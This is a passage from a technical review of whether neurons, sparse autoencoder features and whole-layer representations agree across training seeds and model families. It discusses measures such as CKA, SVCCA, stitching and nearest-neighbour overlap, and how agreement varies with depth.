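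For the last two rows, Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the output layer's vector for each token in the vocabulary, which doesn't require matching neurons between runs. A prediction neuron is closely aligned with a few of these vectors and nearly unrelated to the rest, and a suppression neuron points away from a few of them. The number of such neurons at each depth was very similar in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. This is good evidence for weak universality, since the runs have the same kinds of neurons at the same depths even though most individual neurons have no counterpart.

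The table gives the location of each kind of neuron, but a kind can be common in a layer where few neurons are universal, so the table doesn't show that neurons in the middle recur less. The tests are also better at recognising some kinds than others. A program can easily check whether a neuron responds to the word "on" by labelling every token in the text. Gurnee and colleagues note that neurons for meaning are much harder to test for automatically, and that their method leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered. If those neurons are mostly in the middle, the table underrepresents the middle layers.

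Neurons that are active on a very large share of tokens have low excess correlation between runs. They are mostly in the first quarter of the network, and nearly all of them have output weights that point in almost the opposite direction to their input weights. Early layers therefore contain both some of the most recognisable universal neurons and a group that hardly matches between runs.

### Universal neurons during training

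Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT-2 small runs through training. They compared copies saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training), using 5 million tokens of text:

| Minimum excess correlation | 25% of training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

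Most universal neurons have appeared by a quarter of the way through training, and their share barely grows after the halfway point. The share depends more on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal than on the stage of training. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the number of universal neurons, so a figure such as 5% is hard to interpret unless the threshold is given.

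The 5.7% at three quarters of training is higher than the 4.2% that Gurnee and colleagues found in a finished model of the same design. The gap is probably due to differences in method rather than a fall in agreement late in training. Nandan and colleagues compared the reference run with one other run at a time and averaged the resulting shares, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four runs before applying the threshold. The two studies also used different amounts of text.

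Nandan and colleagues then measured persistence, the probability that a neuron that is universal at one stage is still universal at a later one:

$$P_{\text{persist}}(\ell)=P(\text{universal at } t_2 \mid \text{universal at } t_1,\ \text{layer } \ell)$$

Overall it exceeds 80%. It is U-shaped across depth, lowest in layers 2 to 5 and above 90% in the last two layers, 10 and 11. This looks like the dip that Bali and colleagues found in attention heads, but the low point is earlier. If the numbering starts from 0, layers 2 to 5 are at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.5, while the least stable layer of heads was between 0.4 and 0.8.

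Persistence over training is different from agreement between seeds. Suppose two layers have 1,000 neurons each. In the first, 30 neurons are universal at 200,000 steps and 27 of them still are at 300,000. In the second, 100 are universal and 70 remain so. Persistence is 90% in the first layer and 70% in the second, yet the second has more than twice as many universal neurons at both steps. Persistence also depends on how far above the threshold a layer's universal neurons are. A neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost, though it has hardly changed. A layer with many borderline neurons can therefore have low persistence even if it is barely changing.

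Nandan and colleagues report that setting the outputs of all universal neurons to zero substantially changed a model's next-token probabilities, while doing the same to all non-universal neurons changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 95% of its neurons, which is difficult to believe. The paper also calls the non-universal neurons "control" neurons, so the researchers may have removed a smaller set, but it doesn't give the set's size. A fair test would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layer, with weights of similar size. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing such a neuron would do more damage whether or not other runs had a counterpart.

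The largest effects came from universal neurons in the first layer. That fits the finding that early universal neurons often identify single words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons extend the embedding table, adding information about each token that every later layer can use.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons may be the wrong units to compare. Many respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a model has more properties to represent than it has neurons. If two runs divide the same properties among their neurons differently, few neurons will match.

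A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of more specific parts. For an activation vector h, it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here z is a list of numbers, typically tens of thousands, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token while keeping ĥ close to h. Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE feature. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction, which the SAE multiplies by the activation and adds to its reconstruction. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

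Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared such features between models, and found that middle layers agree most. Their models differ in more than their seed. They compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, for example, and Google's Gemma-2-2B with the larger Gemma-2-9B. For each pair of layers, they proceeded as follows:

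1. Run both models on the same text and pair each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlate best with its own.
2. Discard pairs whose strongest activations include punctuation, spaces or line breaks, and pairs with no word in common among their five strongest activations.
3. Where several features share a partner, discard the extra pairs.
4. List the directions of the remaining features in the same order for both models, and compare the two lists with SVCCA.

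In the last step, each row of the tables represents a feature, whereas in earlier uses of SVCCA each row represented an input. A high score means a linear transformation can roughly map one model's feature directions onto the other's. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs at random.

Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) scored 0.70 when compared with each other, against 0.009 for random pairs. Early layers scored much lower and late layers somewhat lower. Layer 0 never did significantly better than chance. The two Pythia models showed a similar pattern, with the highest scores between their middle layers. Lan and colleagues suggest that middle layers are best at representing concepts, and cite other work that found the most effective steering directions there.

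The score of 0.70 applies only to the feature pairs that survived filtering, typically about 20% of them, with a range of 10% to 30%. It therefore measures whether features with a plausible partner are arranged similarly. A layer could score high or low regardless of how many of its features match.

The number of surviving pairs is only a rough measure of how many features match, because a surviving pair can have a correlation as low as 0.1 and because layers differ in how many features respond to punctuation. The number doesn't always peak in the middle layers. In a comparison of Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, the most pairs survived between layer 1 of each model (7,553 out of a possible 32,768, or 23%). The share was 21% between layer 3 of the smaller model and layer 7 of the larger, and 8% between the two last layers. But when Gemma-1-2B was compared with Gemma-2-2B, the highest share, 28%,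 was for a pair of layers nearer the middle.

The scores can also be sensitive to the filtering. The score for one pair of Pythia layers rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues dropped the features that shared a partner. They also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. The Gemma-2 layers that scored 0.70 on SVCCA scored only 0.195 on RSA, though random pairs scored close to zero. Unlike RSA, SVCCA ignores any stretching of the space. The matched features therefore have related positions in the two models, but the distances between them are only weakly similar.

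Lan and colleagues repeated the comparison for groups of features that each covered one subject. The 24 features about emotions in the two Pythia models scored 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Most other groups also scored clearly above chance. An exception was the group of 21 features about countries in Gemma, which scored 0.39, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a gap that could be due to chance.

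### How much the autoencoder varies

An SAE also starts from random weights. If two models seem to have different features, the models themselves may differ, or the two SAEs may have divided up similar activations in different ways. Training two SAEs from different random weights on the same layer of the same model isolates the second effect.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the feed-forward block of the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They found the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of features, and counted a feature as shared if its input and output weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. By this measure, 42% of features were shared. For a larger SAE on Meta's Llama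 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others, and some of these had clear interpretations.

Lan and colleagues ran a similar check with their own method, using two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same Pythia-70M model. Comparing each layer with itself gave an average score of 0.38, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. Since both SAEs were trained on the same model, the gap must come from the SAEs. They were trained on 100 million tokens, while those in the main Pythia comparison were trained on about 8 billion. Scores from SAEs of different quality are therefore not comparable.

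Reported overlaps between SAE seeds cover an enormous range. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) finds that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features have a one-to-one match in an SAE with another seed, also with a cosine threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and obtained a much higher figure. For each feature i in one SAE, they computed the share of the N = 95 other SAEs that contained a similar direction:

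$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

where e is a feature's direction and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The average was about 0.75. Roughly half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and a tenth in 5% or fewer.

This method lets several features share a partner, but a strict one-to-one matching gave almost the same matches, so sharing doesn't explain the high figure. The design of the SAE has a large effect on overlap. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls when the SAE has more features or uses more of them at once, and rises with longer training. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features reappeared in almost no other SAE. An older design, which penalises large feature activations instead of fixing how many may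 be active, had almost no such features, but it reconstructed the model's activations less accurately.

Unstable features, which fail to reappear, seem to matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of each kind from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions less, even when they removed four times as many to allow for how rarely these features are active. Descriptions of unstable features tended to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases and grammatical roles.

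The unstable features from one SAE also occupy nearly the same part of the activation space as those from another, so they aren't random. That part has fewer dimensions than the part that stable features occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how SAEs can learn different features in the same region. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and put 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well. Two SAEs can therefore represent the same region with different axes, which is a milder form of the problem with the coordinates of the residual stream.

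SAEs are more reproducible in some layers than in others, which complicates comparisons by depth. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. Lan and colleagues found roughly the same pattern between models, so their result could partly reflect where SAEs are most consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found instead that features in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 generally became more stable with depth, although some Pythia models didn't follow this trend. If SAEs on Gemma-2 are least reliable in early layers, that could explain the low scores there, but not the lower scores in late layers, where the SAEs should be most consistent. Some of the difference between Gemma-2's middle and late layers is therefore probably real.

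Training several SAEs on each model would separate differences between models from variation in SAE training, because the overlap between SAEs on the same model sets a ceiling for the overlap between models. Suppose SAEs from two model runs share 40% of their features in a middle layer and 30% in an early one, while two SAEs on the same run share 60% and 35%. The raw overlap between runs is higher in the middle layer, but as a share of the ceiling it is higher in the early layer, at 86% compared with 67%.

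There is good evidence that SAE features reflect something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found hardly any stable features, although automatic methods could still produce convincing descriptions of the features. Lan and colleagues found very little similarity between SAEs trained on a trained Pythia-70M and those trained on a version with random weights. This second control is weaker because it used SAEs trained on only 100 million tokens, which kept few feature pairs even when both models were trained.

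### Dictionaries made of real activations

Another way to deal with SAE randomness is to avoid training an SAE. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary from activations that the model actually produced. They start with the most common ones and go through a text token by token, trying to reconstruct each new activation from a few entries already in the dictionary. If the error is too large, they add the new activation. The procedure has no random starting weights, and each entry has a label that means the same in every model, namely a particular token in a particular passage. Two dictionaries D₀ and D₁ can therefore be compared simply by counting the entries they share:

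$$S=\frac{|D_0\cap D_1|}{|D_0\cup D_1|}$$

Leask and colleagues applied this to five seeds each of GPT-2 small and medium, from the retrained models that Gurnee and colleagues had used. With the dictionaries for all layers combined, runs of the same design scored between 0.56 and 0.59. Two dictionaries of the same size with a score of S share 2S/(1 + S) of their entries, which is about 72% to 74% here.

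That is far higher than the 1% to 4% of neurons that are universal, but much of this overlap may have little to do with the seed. A rare word in an odd context is likely to be hard to reconstruct in any model, and common activations are in every dictionary from the start. Scores between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium were 0.46 to 0.47, or about 63% of entries. Models with the same design therefore overlap by only about ten percentage points more than these two rather different models.

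On Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching each layer to its counterpart in another training run, ITDA chose the right layer of GPT-2 small 88% of the time, compared with 69% for linear CKA and 50% for SVCCA. For GPT-2 medium, the figures were 89%, 61% and 44%. Layers at the same depth in different runs therefore have a good deal in common that distinguishes them from neighbouring layers. But a layer can be closest to its counterpart even if the two are only slightly similar, so these accuracies don't show whether middle layers agree across runs more or less than other layers do.

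Leask and colleagues used ITDA to compare partly trained Pythia models with their finished versions. The dictionaries for the first two layers stopped changing during the last third of training, while those for all later layers were still changing, with deeper layers changing more. By contrast, Nandan and colleagues found that the last layers of GPT-2 small had the most persistent universal neurons. The models differ, but both results could hold in the same model, because a few percent of a layer's neurons can keep their roles while the rest of the layer continues to change.

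## Whole-layer representations across seeds and model families

Most neurons and many attention heads have no close counterpart in another run, but a layer as a whole may still represent the same information in both runs. Researchers test this by comparing all of a layer's activations at once. Some find that agreement declines steadily from input to output, while others find a dip in the middle layers, a peak there, or no trend with depth.

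### Image networks that differ only in seed

Early work used small image classifiers. Raghu and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input settle first during training, and Kornblith and colleagues could usually match a layer to its counterpart in another run. In 2020, Mehrer and colleagues compared copies of an image network that differed only in their initial weights. They found that the first layers agreed closely, while intermediate and later layers differed substantially.

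In 2021, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that when a network is very large for the amount of training data, a long run of consecutive layers can look almost identical by CKA. They called this block structure. It arises because a single direction accounts for most of the variance in these layers and each layer passes it on to the next. The block differs from network to network, so CKA between two networks that differ only in their seed can be low throughout it. Bansal and colleagues cite this as a case where CKA is low across seeds, although they found that such networks can be stitched together with little loss in performance.

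Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained four convolutional image networks on two datasets and fitted maps from each layer to the same layer of a copy trained with another seed. They used three kinds of map: one that only reorders the units, one that rotates the activations, and one that applies any linear transformation. They scored each map by the correlation between the mapped activations and the copy's actual activations.

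Agreement is highest in the earliest layers and declines with depth under all three maps, with no dip in the middle. Rotations do nearly as well as unrestricted linear maps, so the copies differ mostly in their axes. Reordering alone gives scores of 0.72 to 0.83 in each network's best layer and 0.20 to 0.29 in its worst.

Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one copy's activations before matching units, to check whether individual units correspond. For one network trained on ImageNet photographs, the rotation lowered the range of scores across layers from 0.20–0.72 to 0.15–0.58. Individual units match better than arbitrary mixtures of units, but the mixtures still score quite well. Vision transformers showed no such advantage for individual units.

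The high agreement in early layers may partly reflect how Kapoor and colleagues sampled activations. They kept only each convolutional filter's value at the centre of the image. In an early layer, this value depends on a small patch of the image, so it has fewer ways to differ between two networks than in a late layer, where it depends on a much larger area.

Nearly all the agreement appears within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), well before accuracy levels off. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it comes largely from the images and the architecture rather than from the final solution to the task. When they tested the networks on 17 sets of unusual images, early layers still agreed closely, but deeper layers diverged more the further the images were from the training data. How agreement changes with depth therefore depends on the inputs as well as the networks.

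### Language models that differ only in seed

The most detailed comparison by depth in language models is by Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?* They used 25 copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues had trained from different seeds and released in 2022. Each copy has 12 layers. For each layer, Ren and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a sentence, then trained a small network g to turn one copy's sentence vectors into another's. The score is the distance that remains after the mapping:

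$$\delta = \lVert g(X)-Y\rVert_2$$

The mapping network is invertible, so it can bend the space but can't merge two different points. It consists of several steps, each of which splits the vector e into two parts. A step leaves part a unchanged and uses it to rescale and shift part b:

$$e'_a=e_a,\qquad e'_b=e_b\odot\exp\big(s(e_a)\big)+t(e_a)$$

Here s and t are small learned functions, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Because part a is still available afterwards, we can recompute s and t and undo the step exactly.

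The distance between copies is about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, then rises from 0.03 in layer 7 to over 0.06 in layer 12, without falling again near the output. Ren and colleagues suggest that early layers learn low-level features common to all texts, while later layers capture meanings that allow several interpretations. Fine-tuning the copies on a task left the early layers similar but increased the distance in the deep layers to as much as 0.12.

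These distances would be easier to interpret as a share of the variation between sentences. A distance of 0.02 in layer 2 may indicate a worse match than 0.06 in layer 12 if the sentence vectors in layer 2 are much closer together. BERT normalises each token's vector in every layer, which limits changes in scale, but the spread between averaged sentence vectors can still change with depth.

Another problem is the definition of similarity. Ren and colleagues call two models perfectly similar if some smooth invertible map connects their representations. By that definition, layer 1 and layer 12 of one model could be perfectly similar if neither loses information about the sentence. In practice, the mapping network can't learn very complicated maps because its capacity and training data are limited. The result is best read as showing that later layers are harder to translate between seeds.

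It is less clear that the translation has to be nonlinear. Ren and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning pairs of BERTs on three classification tasks and substituting one model's mapped final layer for the other's. On a three-way task about whether one sentence follows from another, the invertible network gave 76% accuracy and linear regression 37%, barely above chance. But the regression baseline looks unreliable. Least squares should come closer to the target than any other linear map on the data used to fit it, yet its reported distance was 0.100, compared with 0.055 for PWCCA (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis), a linear relative of SVCCA. These distances suggest that the comparison was not like for like.

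Ren and colleagues also report that attention weights vary far less between seeds than activations do, with distances of 0.0002 to 0.0004. This seems to contradict Bali and colleagues, who found the residual stream more stable than the heads. Neither comparison establishes which part of the model is more stable, because each compares scores on different scales. Attention weights are generally much smaller than activations, so the distances between them will be smaller too.

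Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, come closer to a fair comparison of attention and feed-forward layers, because they use linear CKA for both. They trained 30 seeds of very small transformers on an artificial language that resembles Python code. Averaged over all 435 pairs of seeds, CKA for attention layers was about 0.25 in both 2-layer and 4-layer models. For feed-forward layers, it was about 0.54 in the 2-layer models and 0.47 in the 4-layer models. Attention was less reproducible, in line with the results on individual heads, but these averages don't show how similarity varies with depth.

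The agreement also depended on the order of the training data. When Schulz and colleagues began by training the 4-layer models on part of the language's grammar, CKA rose from 0.25 to 0.32 in the attention layers but barely changed in the feed-forward layers.

Researchers sometimes compare seeds indirectly, by measuring how similar one model's layers are to each other and then checking whether other seeds show the same pattern. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that these patterns correlate above 0.99 across three seeds of each model. This shows that the runs divide their processing into similar stages, but not that they represent inputs in the same way. Layers 3 and 4 may closely resemble each other within each run even if layer 3 of one run has little in common with layer 3 of another.

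### Stitching and weight averaging

Bansal and colleagues found low stitching penalties between seeds at every layer, so any dip in similarity is probably small. But when they substituted untrained lower layers as a control, the penalty was especially high if the join was deep in the network. Near the input, trained layers have less room to outperform untrained ones, so a low penalty there is weaker evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

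Restricting the stitch shows how much of the match is between individual units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) stitched together two seeds of a small image network, allowing the stitch only to reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. The combined network still came within 10% of the original accuracy at all but one layer, and an unrestricted linear stitch nearly matched the original. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) puts more emphasis on the performance lost under such restrictions. It found that the stitch could be somewhat sparse, with each unit drawing on only a few units of the other network, but that denser combinations performed considerably better.

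Weight averaging is a stricter test. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two trained networks and 𝓛 is the loss, the averaging barrier is

$$\mathcal L\Big(\tfrac12W_1+\tfrac12W_2\Big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(W_1)+\mathcal L(W_2)\big)$$

that is, how much worse the averaged network does than the two originals do on average. To study depth, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, averaged only some layers and took the rest from one of the networks. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could average any single layer without a barrier, although averaging the whole network produced one. They then averaged more and more layers, starting from either end. The shallowest and deepest layers did not cause the barrier, but the middle ones did.

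This is a clear dip in the middle, but in the main experiment the two networks had the same initial weights and differed only in the order of their training data. With different initial weights, the dip remained at a high learning rate. At a low learning rate, averaging the shallow layers also caused a barrier. Adilova and colleagues saw similar patterns in VGG11, an older image network.

The language model experiments mostly averaged one layer at a time. In a small 12-layer GPT-like model, most layers showed no barrier, though some shallow layers did when the initial weights differed and the learning rate was small. Smaller Pythia models trained on different datasets had a clear barrier at the last layer. The lack of a barrier elsewhere is weak evidence of similarity, since a network may tolerate damage to one layer but not to several.

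Averaging also depends on the order of the neurons, so even two networks that compute the same function can have a poor average, and a rise in loss after averaging doesn't show that two layers contain different information. Successful averaging is more informative. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that whenever blending two networks' weights doesn't raise the loss, the blended network's activations in nearly every layer are also a blend of the two networks' activations, in the same proportions.

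### Different model families

Models from different developers vary in training text, size and architecture as well as seed. Two studies of such models find no decline in agreement towards the output, and one finds the strongest agreement in or near the middle.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. All have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The researchers took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and recorded the stream at the last token of each passage.

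They first measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how activations vary within a small neighbourhood. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball has an intrinsic dimension of two, though it occupies three dimensions. They estimated this dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. In a uniform cloud of dimension d, the number of points within a radius r grows as r to the power d, so the distance to a point's 2k-th nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times the distance to its k-th. That ratio is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

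In most of the models, the peak in intrinsic dimension begins around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it comes later, at about layers 17 to 23. Even at the peak, the dimension is only in the tens. The peak is absent in untrained models and grows during training, and it is much smaller when the text's words are shuffled, so it reflects something the models learn about language.

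To compare layers, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance. For each passage i, they found its nearest neighbour j in space A and looked up how close j is to i in space B, ranked among all the passages:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

Here N is the number of passages, and r^B is a passage's rank as a neighbour in B, with 1 being the nearest. If neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, Δ is close to 0. If A doesn't help predict neighbours in B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. Cheng and colleagues treated values up to 0.1 as high agreement. Each of their samples had 10,000 passages, so at that level a passage's nearest neighbour in one model has an average rank of about 500 or better in the other.

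Where the peaks of two models coincide, Δ is consistently low in one or both directions, so the layers at the peak predict one another across models. Some layers outside the peak do too, so a high dimension isn't necessary for agreement. Pythia and OPT have the highest peaks, and their peak layers predict those of other models better than the other way round. This suggests that Pythia and OPT preserve distinctions the other models lose. CKA gave broadly similar patterns.

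OPT's peak layers match earlier layers in the other models, so relative depth is not always the best guide to which layers correspond. The peak also tends to begin earlier in models that predict text better, so the matching layers may shift as models improve.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They also looked at neighbours but used a stricter test. For each of 2,048 web texts, they listed the k = 10 texts with the most similar activations in each of two layers, f and g, and counted the overlap:

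$$M_k(f,g)=\frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big|U_k(x,f)\cap U_k(x,g)\big|$$

where D is the set of texts and U_k(x, f) contains the k nearest neighbours of x in layer f. Two unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of their neighbours. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven neighbours out of ten. Layer 30 of the same Llama model had none in common with its own layer 10, but shared six with layer 40 of Gemma.

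For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours than other layers did. Agreement hardly changed with depth, and middle layers were as similar as early and late ones. In a 2020 study of an older generation of language models, Wu and colleagues found instead that early layers agreed more than later ones.

Wolfram and Schein's flat profile and Cheng and colleagues' peak may be compatible, because their measures penalise changes in neighbour rank differently. A neighbour that falls from 1st to 200th adds little to Δ but counts as a complete miss in a top-ten list. Two models could therefore agree most about broad groups of texts in their middle layers, yet agree about equally on the closest neighbours at every depth. The studies also used passages of different lengths.

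Agreement also depends on the choice of text. Many of the shared neighbours in the example from layers 10 and 20 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Such endings can strongly affect the measure because it uses only the last token's activations. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English texts and another their German translations, overall agreement fell, but the two models' middle layers still resembled each other more than they resembled early or late layers. They also compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on prompts that give instructions, and found much less agreement in the later layers.

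Work on vision models offers a way to score what is common to many models at once. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 models and about 22,000 images of objects. For each model, they made a table of how similar it represents every pair of images to be, then split the table into 50 dimensions. One dimension might group images of animals, for example, and another images with a similar texture. They matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and averaged the squared cosine similarity of each dimension with its matches:

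$$u_{m,k}=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\!\big(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

Here w lists how strongly each image belongs to a dimension, M is the number of models and π(k) is the matching dimension. They also corrected for chance by shuffling the images. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The top score is 64% of the practical ceiling of about 0.84, the typical agreement between repeated analyses of the same model.

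These scores are for the layer just before the output. At three earlier depths, Mahner and colleagues again found that more universal dimensions were easier for people to interpret. The universal dimensions also became more about meaning with depth. So even if models were equally similar at two depths, what they have in common might differ. Dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its table of similarities as universal ones did, so they aren't just noise.

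### How the measure affects the result

Different measures can give different results for the same networks. When Ding and colleagues compared seeds of BERT, changing the seed had a larger effect than a large change in depth under PWCCA, but not under CKA. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of another model from layers only three positions away in the same model, while Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers.

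But CKA was the least sensitive measure when low-variance directions were deleted. The change exceeded the usual difference between seeds once about 55% of the directions were deleted as measured by PWCCA, 85% by Procrustes distance, and 97% by CKA. CKA finds corresponding layers well partly because it concentrates on a few high-variance directions.

An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose a layer in each of two runs has 100 independent directions, one with a variance of 100 and 99 with a variance of 1. The large direction then carries about half of the total variance. The runs may have only the large direction in common or only the 99 small ones. With plenty of data, the scores are:

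| Measure | Only the large direction in common | Only the 99 small directions in common |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Fitted linear map (R²) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average canonical correlation | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The right-hand column resembles block structure, in which each network has its own dominant direction. If that direction appears only in the middle layers, CKA will dip there even if everything else in those layers matches.

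A similar effect might explain why *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found trained models less alike than untrained ones. In the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, which have different architectures, CKA was only 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models but 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained versions with random weights. The untrained models were also more alike under orthogonal Procrustes. Random layers tend to preserve the differences between inputs, so two untrained networks can have similar representations simply because they receive the same text. Training may then add large directions that differ between the models and outweigh what they have in common.

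A high score can also arise by chance. For two unrelated sets of activations that roughly follow a bell curve, linear CKA averages about

$$\frac{D}{D+n}$$

where n is the number of inputs and D is the effective number of directions in each layer. D equals the layer's width if all directions vary equally, and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. With 1,000 inputs, the chance level is about 0.09 for D = 100 and 0.5 for D = 1,000. All layers of a transformer's residual stream have the same width, but D can differ between them. A rise or fall in raw CKA with depth may therefore be a change in the chance level.

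This problem has led researchers to reassess the best-known claim about convergence, the platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image and text models, because all are approaching a common statistical model of reality. Their evidence included rising similarity scores between vision and language models.

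Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why such scores could rise without any convergence. Wider models have a higher chance level on measures such as CKA. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match among all pairs of layers. If the scores for M unrelated pairs vary randomly with a spread of σ around a mean μ, the expected maximum can grow with the number of pairs, up to a bound of the form

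$$\mathbb E[T_{\max}]\le \mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

with C a constant. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that each image was paired with the wrong text, and recomputed the score many times. They took the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, τ, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

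When the published score was the best match over many layers, they also took the best match in each shuffled comparison. A raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25 if τ is 0.80, and stays at 0.85 if τ is 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. The correlation between capability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models are therefore more similar to vision models in which inputs they place close together, but there is little evidence that the overall geometry converges. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They tested it only between language models and models of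 images or video, so we don't yet know whether the correction has a similar effect on comparisons between language models.

The results on nearest neighbours in language models are less exposed to these problems. The chance level for Wolfram and Schein's measure depends only on the number of neighbours and texts, so it is the same at every depth. The chance level for information imbalance is always about 1. But correcting for shuffled inputs doesn't remove similarity that comes from the inputs, and untrained networks would be a better baseline for that. A useful next step would be to apply several of these measures, with both baselines, to every layer of the same set of BERT or Pythia seeds.

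### Agreement by depth in each study

The table compares the main whole-layer results with those for attention heads and SAE features. Between runs of the same design, the dips in the middle layers come from methods that compare attention patterns or average weights neuron by neuron, both of which depend on individual components. Methods that compare the content of a whole layer and allow for a change of axes find either a decline or little change with depth.

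| Study | What it compared | Measure | Greatest agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Seeds of four image networks | Three kinds of fitted map | Earliest layers | Deepest layers |
| Ren and colleagues | 25 seeds of BERT | Distance after an invertible map | Layers 1–6 of 12 | Layer 12 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Seeds of an image network | Linear stitching | Little difference by depth | Little difference by depth |
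| Adilova and colleagues | Image networks, mainly with the same initial weights | Weight averaging | First and last layers | Middle layers |
| Bali and colleagues | Seeds of small language models | Attention patterns | First layers | Relative depth 0.4–0.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five language model families | Information imbalance | Peak in dimension, about layers 7–20 of 32 (17–23 in OPT) | Mostly outside the peak |
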